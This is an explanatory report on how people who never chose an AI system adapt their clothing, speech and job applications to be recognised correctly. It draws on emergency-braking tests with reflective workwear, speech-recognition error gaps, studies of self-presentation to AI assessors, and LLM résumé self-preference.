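# When people change their behavior to stay visible to AI systems they never chose to use

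## What does it mean to stay visible to an AI system you do not use?

Some AI systems have to recognize people who never chose to use them, and some of those people change how they dress, speak, write or move to be recognized correctly. A worker repairing an American highway at night is a simple case. A federal rule requires everyone who works near traffic on a federally aided highway to wear high-visibility clothing, and OSHA (2009), the US workplace safety agency, interpreted employers' general duty to protect their staff as requiring it in other road work zones too. The clothing is meant for human eyes. The highway authorities based their rule on workers' need "to be seen by those who drive or operate vehicles", since a driver who sees a worker sooner has more time to avoid an accident.

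Many passing cars now also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects an imminent collision, usually with cameras and radar, and brakes if the driver does not. The worker's clothing therefore has to be detectable by this software as well as visible to drivers. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports track tests of four cars. At night, two avoided a dummy more often when it wore a road worker's reflective outfit, one avoided it in either outfit, and the fourth, a Honda Accord, never detected it in the reflective one. Each car made only five runs per outfit, so the smaller differences may be chance. Reflective strips on moving limbs, which help drivers recognize a person, may explain the Accord's result. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash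 prevention sensors* (2025), researcher David Kidd thinks such strips probably confounded the sensors of two other models.

The worker cannot dress for each car. There is one outfit, the rules prescribe it, and nobody at the roadside can tell which software is approaching. (Leaving the outfit off would be a bad idea anyway, since a driver who sees the worker early never needs the software.)

### Users and non-users

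The worker is a *non-user* of the car's software. A non-user is someone who did not choose to use an AI system but whom the system acts on or must notice. A *blind spot* is a kind of person, appearance or behavior that a particular system misses or misreads more often than others. A single missed pedestrian is not a blind spot. Blind spots can also differ between systems. The reflective outfit seems to be one for the Accord but not for the Toyota Camry, which avoided the dummy every time.

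*Adaptation* is a change a person makes in appearance, speech, wording or conduct so that an AI system recognizes them correctly. A change made with that aim counts even if it fails. Standing under a lamp so that a car's camera picks up one's outline would count, but putting on the outfit for human drivers would not.

In this report, a non-user is someone who did not choose the AI system they are trying to stay visible to. Researchers use several related terms, but none quite fits. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport and focused on bystanders, or "incidentally co-present persons", a term that doesn't cover a job applicant. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) uses "decision subjects" for people directly subject to a decision that an AI system makes or supports, but a pedestrian is not a decision subject in any ordinary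 sense. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) write about "non-interacting" stakeholders, who do not directly or intentionally deal with the system. That excludes a caller who talks to speech recognition software because the company offers no other way to reach it.

Choice comes in degrees. The applicant chose to apply, but not to have software read the application. Whether someone is a user or a non-user also depends on the situation. When the Accord's owner steps into the road, they become a non-user of the next car.

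Consent matters because a user has at least accepted some risk in return for some benefit. Li and colleagues examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most of them harmed people or groups who had not chosen to interact with it and who rarely shared in the benefits. But the most common cause was malicious use, largely deepfakes, and being the victim of a deepfake is a different problem from going unrecognized. Sensational cases are also more likely to reach the incident databases. Li and colleagues cite another analysis, of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, the vast majority of which harmed the person interacting with the system. So it is unclear whether non-users suffer more harm overall, but those who are harmed did not agree to the risk.

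Non-users also usually cannot opt out. A user can delete an app, but a pedestrian who wants to avoid AEB would have to stay off the roads, and an applicant who objects to screening software may have to give up the job.

They seldom know how the system works, either. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the fact sheet on the same track tests, tells drivers to read the owner's manual to learn which safety systems their car has and how they operate, but pedestrians have no manual. It advises people on foot to use crosswalks, look both ways and take extra care at night, "even while wearing high-visibility clothing". That is sensible, but it leaves pedestrians to make up for a weakness that only the manufacturer can inspect. AAA's full report does ask manufacturers to fix it. Passengers at the airport that Brown and colleagues studied have a milder form of the same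 gap in knowledge, since they meet a particular robot once and have to rely on ordinary competence and general expectations.

Finally, non-users lack the channels that users have for complaining to the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it on people. They have no account with either and may not even know that an error occurred, since a wrongly rejected applicant sees only a rejection. Li and colleagues note that harmed non-users often depend on indirect and inefficient remedies, such as lawsuits, which leaves developers little incentive to look for such harms. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* adds that users, developers and deployers sometimes exploit a system's opacity to evade liability. The human who makes the final decision could speak up for the person affected, but often has no incentive to.

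### Four responses

Staying visible to an AI system can mean adapting so that it hears you correctly. For example, if a telephone system keeps getting a caller's surname wrong, the caller may repeat it slowly and in a flatter accent.

Some people try to hide from an AI system rather than stay visible to it, like a shopper who pulls down a cap in front of a store's face recognition camera. Others game the system for a result they do not deserve, like an applicant who lists a programming language she has never used because she expects the screening software to look for it.

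Many people do not adapt at all. Some do not know there is a problem, like a pedestrian in a dark coat who has no idea how the approaching car handles dark coats. For some, adapting takes too much effort, as for an applicant who has no time to rewrite a résumé for forty employers. Some are unable to adapt, such as a caller who stutters. Others refuse, perhaps because they see no reason to drop their own accent for software that misreads it. These reasons call for different remedies, since a leaflet could inform the pedestrian but would not help the caller.

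The same act can be honest adaptation or gaming, depending on whether the result the person wants would be correct. If the applicant knows the programming language and left it out because it seemed obvious, adding it is honest adaptation. Hiding and gaming raise questions about surveillance and fraud, while staying visible concerns people who want the system to get them right. Some of them adapt, and others do not and suffer from its mistakes.

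### How a system misses someone

Most of these systems contain a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "person" and "not a person", or "invite to interview" and "reject". It uses *features*, which are measurable properties of a case, such as the outline and movement of a shape in a camera image, the pitch and timing of a sound, or the words in a résumé. A typical classifier combines the features into a score and compares the score with a *threshold*. If a braking system brakes for anything that scores 0.7 or more as a person, and a worker in reflective strips scores 0.6, the car does not brake. This error, a "no" where the correct answer is "yes", is called a *missed detection*, or false negative.

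A person adapts by changing a measurable feature, hoping to raise the score above the threshold. They usually don't know what the score was, which features went into it, or where the threshold is. The developer could instead lower the threshold to 0.5. The car would then brake for the worker, but also for more shadows and drifting plastic bags, which is why developers don't set the threshold to zero.

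Whether adaptation harms the system depends on who else can adapt. In *detection*, the system should recognize everyone present. AEB is the standard example, and speech recognition is another, because every caller's words should be transcribed correctly. People gain nothing undeserved by being recognized as people, even when they are playing a prank. Brown and colleagues mention early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. The children were a nuisance, but a robot that registered them was still correct. The things a detector should ignore are mostly objects, such as lampposts, which cannot adapt.

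In *selection*, such as hiring or credit, some applicants ought to be refused, and they can adapt too. In an invented example, 40 of 100 applicants could do the job. The software passes 30 of them and 6 of the other 60, so 83% of the people it passes are suitable. Then advice circulates about which phrases the software rewards. The 10 suitable applicants it had missed use those phrases and get through, but so do 20 more unsuitable ones. The software now passes all 40 suitable applicants and 26 others, and the suitable share falls to 61%. This gives the employer a reason to raise the threshold, and if it does, honest applicants must do more to reach it. Researchers use the term *social burden* for the average minimum effort or expense that deserving people need to get a positive result.

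*Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their features, with effort or expense, to get a better result. Much of it concerns subjects whose interests conflict with the system's, as in the hiring example. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) covers a case closer to pedestrian detection, in which people also want correct predictions, so their changes can improve results for both themselves and the system. Its example is a recommendation service that customers chose to use. Pedestrians' incentives align with the system's in the same way, but pedestrians did not choose the system and have far less chance to learn which changes help.

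Employers and applicants also share some interests, since an employer loses something when software rejects a good applicant. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) makes this point in general terms and builds on it by training classifiers with an added penalty for bad social outcomes. In its experiments, this produced large social benefits with a small loss of accuracy.

One product can involve both settings. Software that conducts job interviews first transcribes the answers, which it should do accurately for every applicant, and then scores them, when some applicants should do badly. An applicant who speaks more slowly so that the software transcribes them correctly is not misleading anyone about their ability to do the job.

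When people adapt to an AI system, they also change the data it receives. Developers fit a classifier to past examples, and *distribution shift* occurs when the cases it processes in use differ from those examples. Some shifts are unrelated to the system, such as winter coats appearing in November, while others happen because the system is there. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers habitually overlook the second kind. The usual formal model of a learning agent assumes a fixed rule for how the world moves from one state to the next, but once people respond to the agent, that rule depends on the agent's behavior. In algorithmic hiring, one of the paper's examples, candidates may adjust their résumés, and recruiters may then recalibrate their criteria. The paper's argument is structural, and it does not estimate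 how many candidates do this.

Developers commonly deal with distribution shift by *retraining*, or fitting the model again on data collected while its previous version was in use. If people adapted to that version, the new data contain their adapted behavior and the errors that affected people who did not adapt.

### Legibility work

Adapting takes effort even when the change is small. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) call this effort *legibility work*, which they define as "additional effort to make ongoing activity interpretable to an AI system".

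SpotMe is a browser assistant that monitors the user's screen, speech, mouse and keyboard, then decides whether to help, ask first or stay silent. Sixteen people used it for about 90 minutes each to explore a public data dashboard. Partway through, the researchers showed them a panel listing what SpotMe had sensed and why it had acted or stayed silent. Two participants then changed their behavior. One highlighted text "on purpose" because "I know it looks for my clicks", and the other began asking leading questions, expecting SpotMe to respond to them. Three more described how they would have to make themselves understood if one of its inputs were off. One of them, imagining SpotMe without its microphone, expected to click and scroll more deliberately and found even the thought a little tiring.

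Five people out of 16 is not many, and the setting encouraged the behavior. Participants had to think aloud, and speech was one of the things SpotMe sensed. All of them had also seen the panel. Khan and colleagues therefore do not claim that seeing the panel caused the extra effort.

The participants were also users who had agreed to take part, were paid, and could switch off any of SpotMe's senses. Applying the idea to non-users therefore extends it beyond what was studied. The definition allows this because it doesn't require people to have chosen the system, but the study didn't measure how often non-users do such work or how much it burdens them.

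The closest evidence on non-users comes from robots in public places. Brown and colleagues review field studies in which people clear space for delivery robots and adjust their own movements around them, though the companies present these robots as fully autonomous. Researchers call this "accommodation work". In Tallinn, passers-by freed robots stuck in the snow, and *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports the ethical concern that they were doing free labor for a delivery company. The same paper cites earlier findings that even incidental encounters with robots change how non-users behave. However, freeing a robot from the snow helps it move rather than recognize a person. These studies make it plausible that non-users also work to make themselves recognizable to AI systems, but they don't measure that work.

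Such work may go worse for non-users because they cannot see which signals the system has picked up. SpotMe's participants could, so the one who highlighted text had good reason to think the system would detect the highlighting. A road worker has to guess, and may put the same effort into a change that makes the next car less likely to brake.

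## Can people on foot make themselves visible to automated cars?

Clothing can change whether a car with automatic emergency braking brakes for a pedestrian, but clothing that helps with one car can make another less likely to brake. The most detailed evidence comes from a study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing their path at night.

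The dummy wore one of four outfits: a black sweatshirt and pants, the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket over black pants, or a white sweatshirt and pants. The reflective material was retroreflective, meaning it returns light toward its source, so it looks bright to a driver sitting behind the headlights. Street lighting at the crosswalk was either off, 10 lux, or 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends.

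In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024), Kidd and Spivey reported that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The Forester hit it once, in a run with reflective strips and 10 lux of light, after losing more than 80% of its speed. The table shows the average percentage of speed the other two cars lost before reaching the dummy, using low beams.

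| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

A 39% reduction means hitting the dummy at about 15 mph instead of 25, and an 84% reduction means hitting it at 4 mph.

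In this table, the best clothing for a pedestrian depends on the car and the lighting. For the CR-V, white is best on a lit street, and nothing works on an unlit one. For the CX-5, the jacket is best until the lighting reaches 20 lux, when plain black is better, so no single outfit is best for a walk from a dark road to a well-lit crosswalk.

The Forester's single collision implies that it made roughly 50 runs, or about four for each combination of clothing and light. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, as may the CR-V's oddly better performance at 10 lux than at 20 when the dummy wore white. I doubt that chance explains the result for the strips, because neither the CR-V nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing them at any lighting level.

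On the unlit road, high beams raised the speed reduction for a dummy in black from 0% to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5. In both cars, high beams helped more than any change of clothes did under low beams, but only the driver can turn them on.

The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, the second best, in IIHS's nighttime test, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue pants. A car can evidently do well with one outfit and fail with others, so a buyer who checked the rating would have learned little about how the car responds to a road worker.

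### The tests on real workwear

IIHS put its strips on black clothing, but road workers' gear is usually bright orange or yellow, so the result might not have applied to that gear. AAA's 2025 test, also at 25 mph, used the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. With that clothing, results ranged from better avoidance to no detection at all, so bright colors do not solve the problem in every car.

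The same test found that cars are getting better at avoiding pedestrians in ordinary clothing. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news report from the association of US state highway officials, the cars that AAA tested in 2019 avoided none of the nighttime collisions, while those it tested in 2025 avoided 60%. Four cars are a small sample, but the improvement is large.

The newest results come from the German motoring club ADAC (2026), which in October 2026 announced what it called a dangerous safety gap in emergency braking systems. It tested six current models in the dark: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Hesse's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six detected an adult in an ordinary warning vest and stopped in time, but nearly all reacted too late or not at all when the adult wore standard reflective workwear.

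The result for children is worse, because there the reflective clothing turned a success into a failure. All six cars detected a child dummy in dark clothes. Nearly all failed once the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing who ran into the road from behind a parked car. (Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) goes further and credits the Mercedes with responding properly in every case.)

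ADAC modeled its runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European program that rates cars for safety, but chose a separate reference speed for each car. The results therefore can't be used to rank the six cars, but they show how clothing affected each car's response, which is what a pedestrian would want to know.

These cars are also newer than the ones IIHS tested and come from six manufacturers, so the reflective clothing problem is probably not limited to two Japanese models from 2023.

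### Why reflective clothing can defeat the software

ADAC thinks the fault is more likely to be in the software that classifies road users than in the sensors. This is reasonable, because if a car stops for a child in dark clothes, its sensors can detect a child at that distance, and reflective material returns more light to its camera. So the information probably reaches the car, and the software then misclassifies it.

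A 2018 crash shows how this kind of error can happen, although reflective clothing did not cause it. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between labeling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labeled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. Its developers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

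The position of reflectors on clothing seems to matter. Auto24 reports that low reflectors confuse the systems. That fits the ordinary vest, which covers only the torso and caused no trouble, and a small child with a reflective school bag. It also fits the Mazda, which slowed for a reflective jacket but ignored strips on the limbs. The Honda doesn't fit, since it ignored both.

One possible explanation is that bright bands on dark legs break a person up into separate bright patches that look more like roadside posts than a person walking. Manufacturers could check this guess by looking at how their software labels each frame as a car approaches someone wearing the bands.

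The sensors may still be part of the problem. Strong reflections can overexpose a camera image and hide the pedestrian's outline. Kidd and Spivey write that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms "too brittle" for the ways pedestrians look at night. Some production cars can handle reflective clothing, as the Forester and the Mercedes did, but the other cars might not be able to with the sensors they have.

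If ADAC is right, manufacturers could fix many cars already on the road with a software update, and the club has asked them to do so quickly. A fix that required new sensors would mostly be limited to new cars.

### Should pedestrians still wear it?

ADAC says yes, and I think that is right on present evidence, because human drivers still do most of the braking. Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, a German advice page for parents, uses figures from ADAC's foundation. A driver can see a person in dark clothing from 25 meters, in light clothing from 40 and in reflective clothing from 140. At 50 km/h a car needs about 40 meters to stop, including the driver's reaction time. A driver who first sees a child at 25 meters will therefore hit the child unless one of them moves out of the way. A driver who sees the child at 140 meters has about ten seconds to react.

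Automatic emergency braking (AEB) matters only when the driver has failed to brake, so the chance of a collision is roughly the chance that the driver misses the pedestrian multiplied by the chance that the software then misses them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers miss 100 of every 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothes and 10 of every 1,000 in reflective clothes. If the software then misses 20% of the first group and all of the second, 20 people in dark clothes are hit and 10 in reflective clothes, so reflective clothing still halves the danger. With these driver figures, the advice to wear it would stop being right only if the software missed fewer than 10% of the people in dark clothes whom drivers had missed.

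If the manufacturer then improves the software so that it misses only 5% of people in dark clothes, without fixing its blind spot for reflective clothes, collisions involving people in dark clothes fall to 5, while those involving people in reflective clothes stay at 10. Pedestrians who follow the advice to wear reflective clothes are now worse off than those who ignore it. In general, reflective clothing helps as long as it reduces drivers' miss rate by a larger factor than it increases the software's.

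No one knows the real numbers, but it is fairly clear that on most roads the wearer has little to lose when the software fails at night. Earlier IIHS research found that AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. AAA's improvement from 0% to 60% suggests that this will change, and that the wearer will lose more from the blind spot as the systems get better for everyone else.

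The calculation also treats the two kinds of miss as independent. If drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to brake, they will miss more pedestrians of every kind, and the ones in reflective workwear will have no backup. Hesse likewise says that drivers should not rely blindly on the assistance system.

In these tests, engineers changed the clothes on a dummy, so they did not observe anyone adapting. People wear reflective clothing so that human drivers can see them, and the motoring clubs' advice has the same purpose. A pedestrian who wanted to dress to be detected by the software would have no good advice to follow, because the best outfit in the IIHS study depended on the car and the light.

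Other kinds of adaptation are possible, at least in principle. In *Radarsichtbarkeit von Zweirädern*, the Swiss motoring club TCS tested two-wheelers fitted with radar reflectors, which are designed for the sensor rather than for human eyes. On average across the test cars, the reflector made adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, react earlier. But the benefit varied by car. The Mercedes kept a greater distance throughout, the Volvo improved only for some positions on the road, and the Audi hardly changed. The reflector is also a device for bicycles and scooters, and a pedestrian would have to carry it. Electronic beacons that broadcast a person's position raise a similar problem, along with the question of who should have to buy them.

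### People who are harder to detect in any clothes

A road worker can change clothes, but some detection failures depend on traits that people cannot change, such as their height, their skin color or the way they move.

Children are the best-documented case. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on 8,311 street images in which they had labeled people's age, gender and skin tone. The share of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the share of adults. Children are shorter, so they fill less of the image, and parked cars hide them more easily.

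ADAC's test suggests that commercial systems can do better, since all six cars detected the child dummy in dark clothes. But a track test uses one dummy in a few set scenarios, while street images include children who are far away, half hidden or in a crowd. The two results are compatible, and neither measures how often cars miss children on actual roads.

The evidence on skin tone is less settled. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found that standard detection models were less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin, even after accounting for time of day and partly hidden pedestrians. The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* also reported a gap, of about 7.5%, and mentioned dark skin in its title. The revised version has a new title and makes age its main finding.

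Both studies tested research models on camera images. Cars sold to the public may use other models, and many add radar, which does not register skin color. I think a skin tone gap in commercial cars is plausible but unproven. It should be easy for a manufacturer to check by running its own detector on labeled images, as the studies did.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design research center in Toronto, tested how several models for guiding automated cars through intersections responded to a friend of hers who moves her wheelchair backward by pushing with her feet. All of the models would have driven on and hit her. The developers asked Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more data about wheelchairs. When she did, the models made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because they had learned how wheelchairs usually move.

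This anecdote is about early systems, and current ones may handle her friend correctly. But a larger dataset will not necessarily solve the problem it describes. If most wheelchair users in the data travel forward, more data strengthens the software's prediction that wheelchairs travel forward.

These people can do little to make themselves easier to detect. Children cannot make themselves taller, and few people would accept that someone should lighten their skin to cross a road. Treviranus's friend could in theory travel in the usual direction, but she moves backward because that is how she is able to move. The remaining options are to wait until no cars are coming or to stay at home.

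### Do people behave differently near driverless cars?

So far the car has had a driver. When it has none, the software must detect everyone, and a pedestrian can no longer make eye contact or wave to settle who goes first. (The AEB results do not carry over directly, because driverless taxis usually have more sensors, often including lidar, which measures distance with laser light.)

Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, predicted in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2016) that people would become less careful around automated cars. He modeled a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which a pedestrian and a driver each choose whether to go or give way. If both go, they collide, which is far worse for the pedestrian. The law often gives the pedestrian priority, but many people wait anyway, because the driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop.

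Pedestrians can be much surer that an automated car will stop for them than that a human driver will, because they know its developer has programmed it to obey the law and avoid collisions. They can therefore step out "with impunity", in Millard-Ball's phrase. He expected this to favor neighborhoods built around walking. It would also slow automated cars in busy cities, which might discourage people from using them.

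The logic is easier to judge with a simplified calculation. Let *b* be the benefit of crossing now instead of waiting, *h* the harm of being hit, and *q* the chance that the car fails to stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *h*, or equivalently *q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting, stepping out is worth the risk only if *q* is below about 1 in 100,000. The prediction therefore depends on the pedestrian being almost certain that the car has detected them and will stop. A person in one of the car's blind spots has a higher *q* and should wait, but if they don't know about the blind spot, they will step out like everyone else and could be killed.

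If Millard-Ball is right, the gain in freedom goes mainly to people whom the software detects reliably. The pedestrians he describes change their behavior because they assume they will be recognized, not in order to be recognized.

Pedestrians showed little boldness toward a seemingly driverless car in an early field study, *Ghost Driver* (2016). Dirk Rothenbücher, Jamy Li and colleagues at Stanford hid the driver inside a car seat costume and watched 67 people encounter the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians said afterward that they had seen no driver, yet most dealt with the car smoothly, much as they would with any other. They had trouble when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

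This is weak evidence against the prediction. Most of those people were meeting a driverless car for the first time, whereas the pedestrians Millard-Ball describes are bold because they have learned that such cars always stop. A fair test would follow the same crossings over months or years as driverless taxis became common, and compare how people there treat cars with and without a driver. It would also have to separate the effect of having no driver from the effect of braking early and keeping a distance, since people might also walk out in front of a cautious human driver.

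Some people seem to have learned to exploit the cars' caution. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the hood would immobilize a driverless taxi, and they used this to protest against the companies. Passengers in such taxis have also reported strangers standing in front of the car to keep it from leaving. These people were confident that the car would detect them and stay put. But they were protesting or harassing passengers, so their actions do not show how often ordinary pedestrians step off the curb a little earlier than they used to.

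By contrast, people tend to make room for slower machines such as delivery robots. A sidewalk robot is unlikely to kill anyone, so fear of being hit can't be the main reason. People may step aside partly out of politeness or curiosity, and probably partly because it's the quickest way past a robot that has stopped. The same person might make way for a robot on the sidewalk and then step out in front of a driverless taxi, having learned what each machine will do.

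## How do people change their speech, writing and job applications for AI?

The braking tests used dummies, but researchers have questioned or watched real people dealing with speech recognition, hiring software and monitoring devices. Many of them adapt, though they usually have to guess what the system rewards. In a field experiment in Kenya that could check such guesses, more changes went in the wrong direction than in the right one.

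### Speaking so that software understands

Researchers measure the mistakes of speech recognition software with the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words the person said, and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted. At a rate of 0.35, the software makes three or four mistakes in a ten-word sentence.

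In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the clips for length and for the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The difference in usefulness was larger than these averages suggest. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is unusable, the systems failed on 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

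The cause of the gap matters for anyone trying to adapt. Speech recognition at the time combined an acoustic model, which matches sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts the next words. The fault probably lay in the acoustic models, because the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues found little wrong with the vocabularies or language models. The systems' vocabularies contained 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. Publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better overall, although they rated "he's a pastor" as more likely than "he a pastor", a form common in African American Vernacular English.

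Avoiding slang would therefore have helped a Black caller only a little. To be understood, the caller would have had to change pronunciation or rhythm, which is harder to keep up for a whole conversation. Some evidence suggests this could have worked. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of the dialect, and their median error rate of 0.20 was close to the 0.18 of white speakers in Sacramento. But this comparison is between different people, and nobody recorded the same person speaking both ways.

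For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 Black Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology, filming short videos on their phones and answering questions about what had gone wrong. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they talk to get better results. One described speaking "real clear" and leaving out slang, though leaving out slang probably helped less.

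The share of participants who adapted is almost certainly higher than the share among Black Americans in general. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google, chose the 30 participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey, and took only those who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. People who blame their own speech are the most likely to change it. The study also had no white participants for comparison, and people of any race sometimes repeat themselves to a phone.

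In the diaries, 20 participants said that adapting bothered them, 16 were frustrated, ten were angry and five felt self-conscious. Of the 28 who adapted, 15 agreed that they had to because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, while eight strongly disagreed. One young woman objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

Mengesha and colleagues did not compare transcripts of natural and adapted speech, so they could not say how often the changes helped. Some changes may have been unrelated to dialect. Earlier research they cite found that speakers lengthen their vowels after a recognition error, which people from any region might do. Several of the same researchers later examined the speech itself, and according to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), African American English speakers adjusted their rate and pitch to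 their audience.

These participants were users who could type when dictation failed, and some did. A caller whose bank answers the phone with speech recognition can't switch to typing. Another person on the line would adapt to the caller by asking a question or getting used to an accent. Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher in technical communication, told Scientific American, in *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, that she could not "negotiate with these devices" unless she adapted her language.

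Developers have trained speech recognition on far more recordings since both studies, so the 2020 error rates are a poor guide to the gap in 2026. Neither study covered phone lines, clinics or courts, where the speaker seldom chooses the software and mistakes can be serious. Even if the gap were smaller in percentage points, some people would still have to do more to be understood. If the rates had hypothetically fallen to 0.07 and 0.04, the software would transcribe most sentences correctly for both groups, but the first group would still have to repeat a surname or the name of a drug nearly twice as often.

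### Describing oneself to an AI assessor

Callers find out quickly when the software has misheard them, but job applicants get no such signal, so they rely on a general idea of what AI is like. Across 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will judge them.

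In the basic experiment, the researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college. They told half that an AI would assess how they approached a task and the other half that a person would, then asked them how they would approach it. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical than the other group did (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82).

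People also present themselves favorably to human assessors, so another study included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting an AI. If 5.42 is close to the truth, people exaggerated for both assessors, and more than twice as much for the AI.

People can call themselves analytical on a survey without consequences or trade-offs. A more demanding study had 1,789 people rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranking determined whether they could join a research pool, and moving one attribute up meant moving another down. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 for an evenly mixed list and less for a more analytical one. The median total was 18 when a person would assess the participants and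 16 when an algorithm would.

Those differences are less than half a point on a seven-point scale, much smaller than de Bellis suggests in the University of St.Gallen's press release, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), which quotes him saying "We become what we believe AI wants to see" and that our humanity is lost in the process. But small shifts can matter near a cutoff. In one of the studies, Goergen and colleagues supposed that an employer accepted only candidates scoring above 6, and calculated that 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, because when people answer the same questions twice, several days apart, some will move above the cutoff and others will fall below it.

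The researchers traced the effect to a belief about AI. When they asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, those participants ranked themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In another study, participants read a paragraph saying it was a misjudgment to think algorithms cannot process emotions and intuition. They then described themselves as *less* analytical than people facing a human did.

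Nobody in these experiments knew what the assessor valued, and their beliefs about it may be wrong. Software that screens applicants for social work could well reward warmth, in which case applicants who play it down do so for no benefit. Employers cannot entirely fix this by leaving the final decision to a person. When participants learned that an AI would handle only the first stages, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

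Evidence from real applicants is more limited. The researchers advertised two identical jobs on the freelancing site Upwork and told some of the 278 applicants that an AI would assess them and the others that a human would. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, the AI group rated themselves 4.41 on average and the human group 4.02, but the researchers could not guarantee that the site assigned people at random. They also surveyed 1,421 candidates who had taken a real game-based hiring test. Candidates who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behavior more, though the correlation was only 0.12.

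### Résumés that suit the machine reading them

Applicants may have a better reason to adapt their résumés, because large language models seem to prefer AI-written text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before these models became common. They had several models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, write their own versions, and then used the same models as judges.

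Most models favored their own version of a résumé over the human-written one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the paper's measure of this bias, major models scored between 67% and 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. This gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

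Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for ten places, and a model-written résumé makes an applicant 60% more likely to get one. Someone who would rather not use a model would then be under pressure to use one.

| Applicants using the model | Chance with own résumé | Chance with model-written résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| 50 | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| 99 | 6.3% | 10.04% |
| All 100 | – | 10% |

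At every stage, an applicant does better by switching. The last person to hold out has lost more than a third of her original chance without changing anything, and her résumé reveals the most about how its applicant writes. Once everybody has switched, each applicant has the same 10% chance as at the start, and the employer has 100 résumés in the same style.

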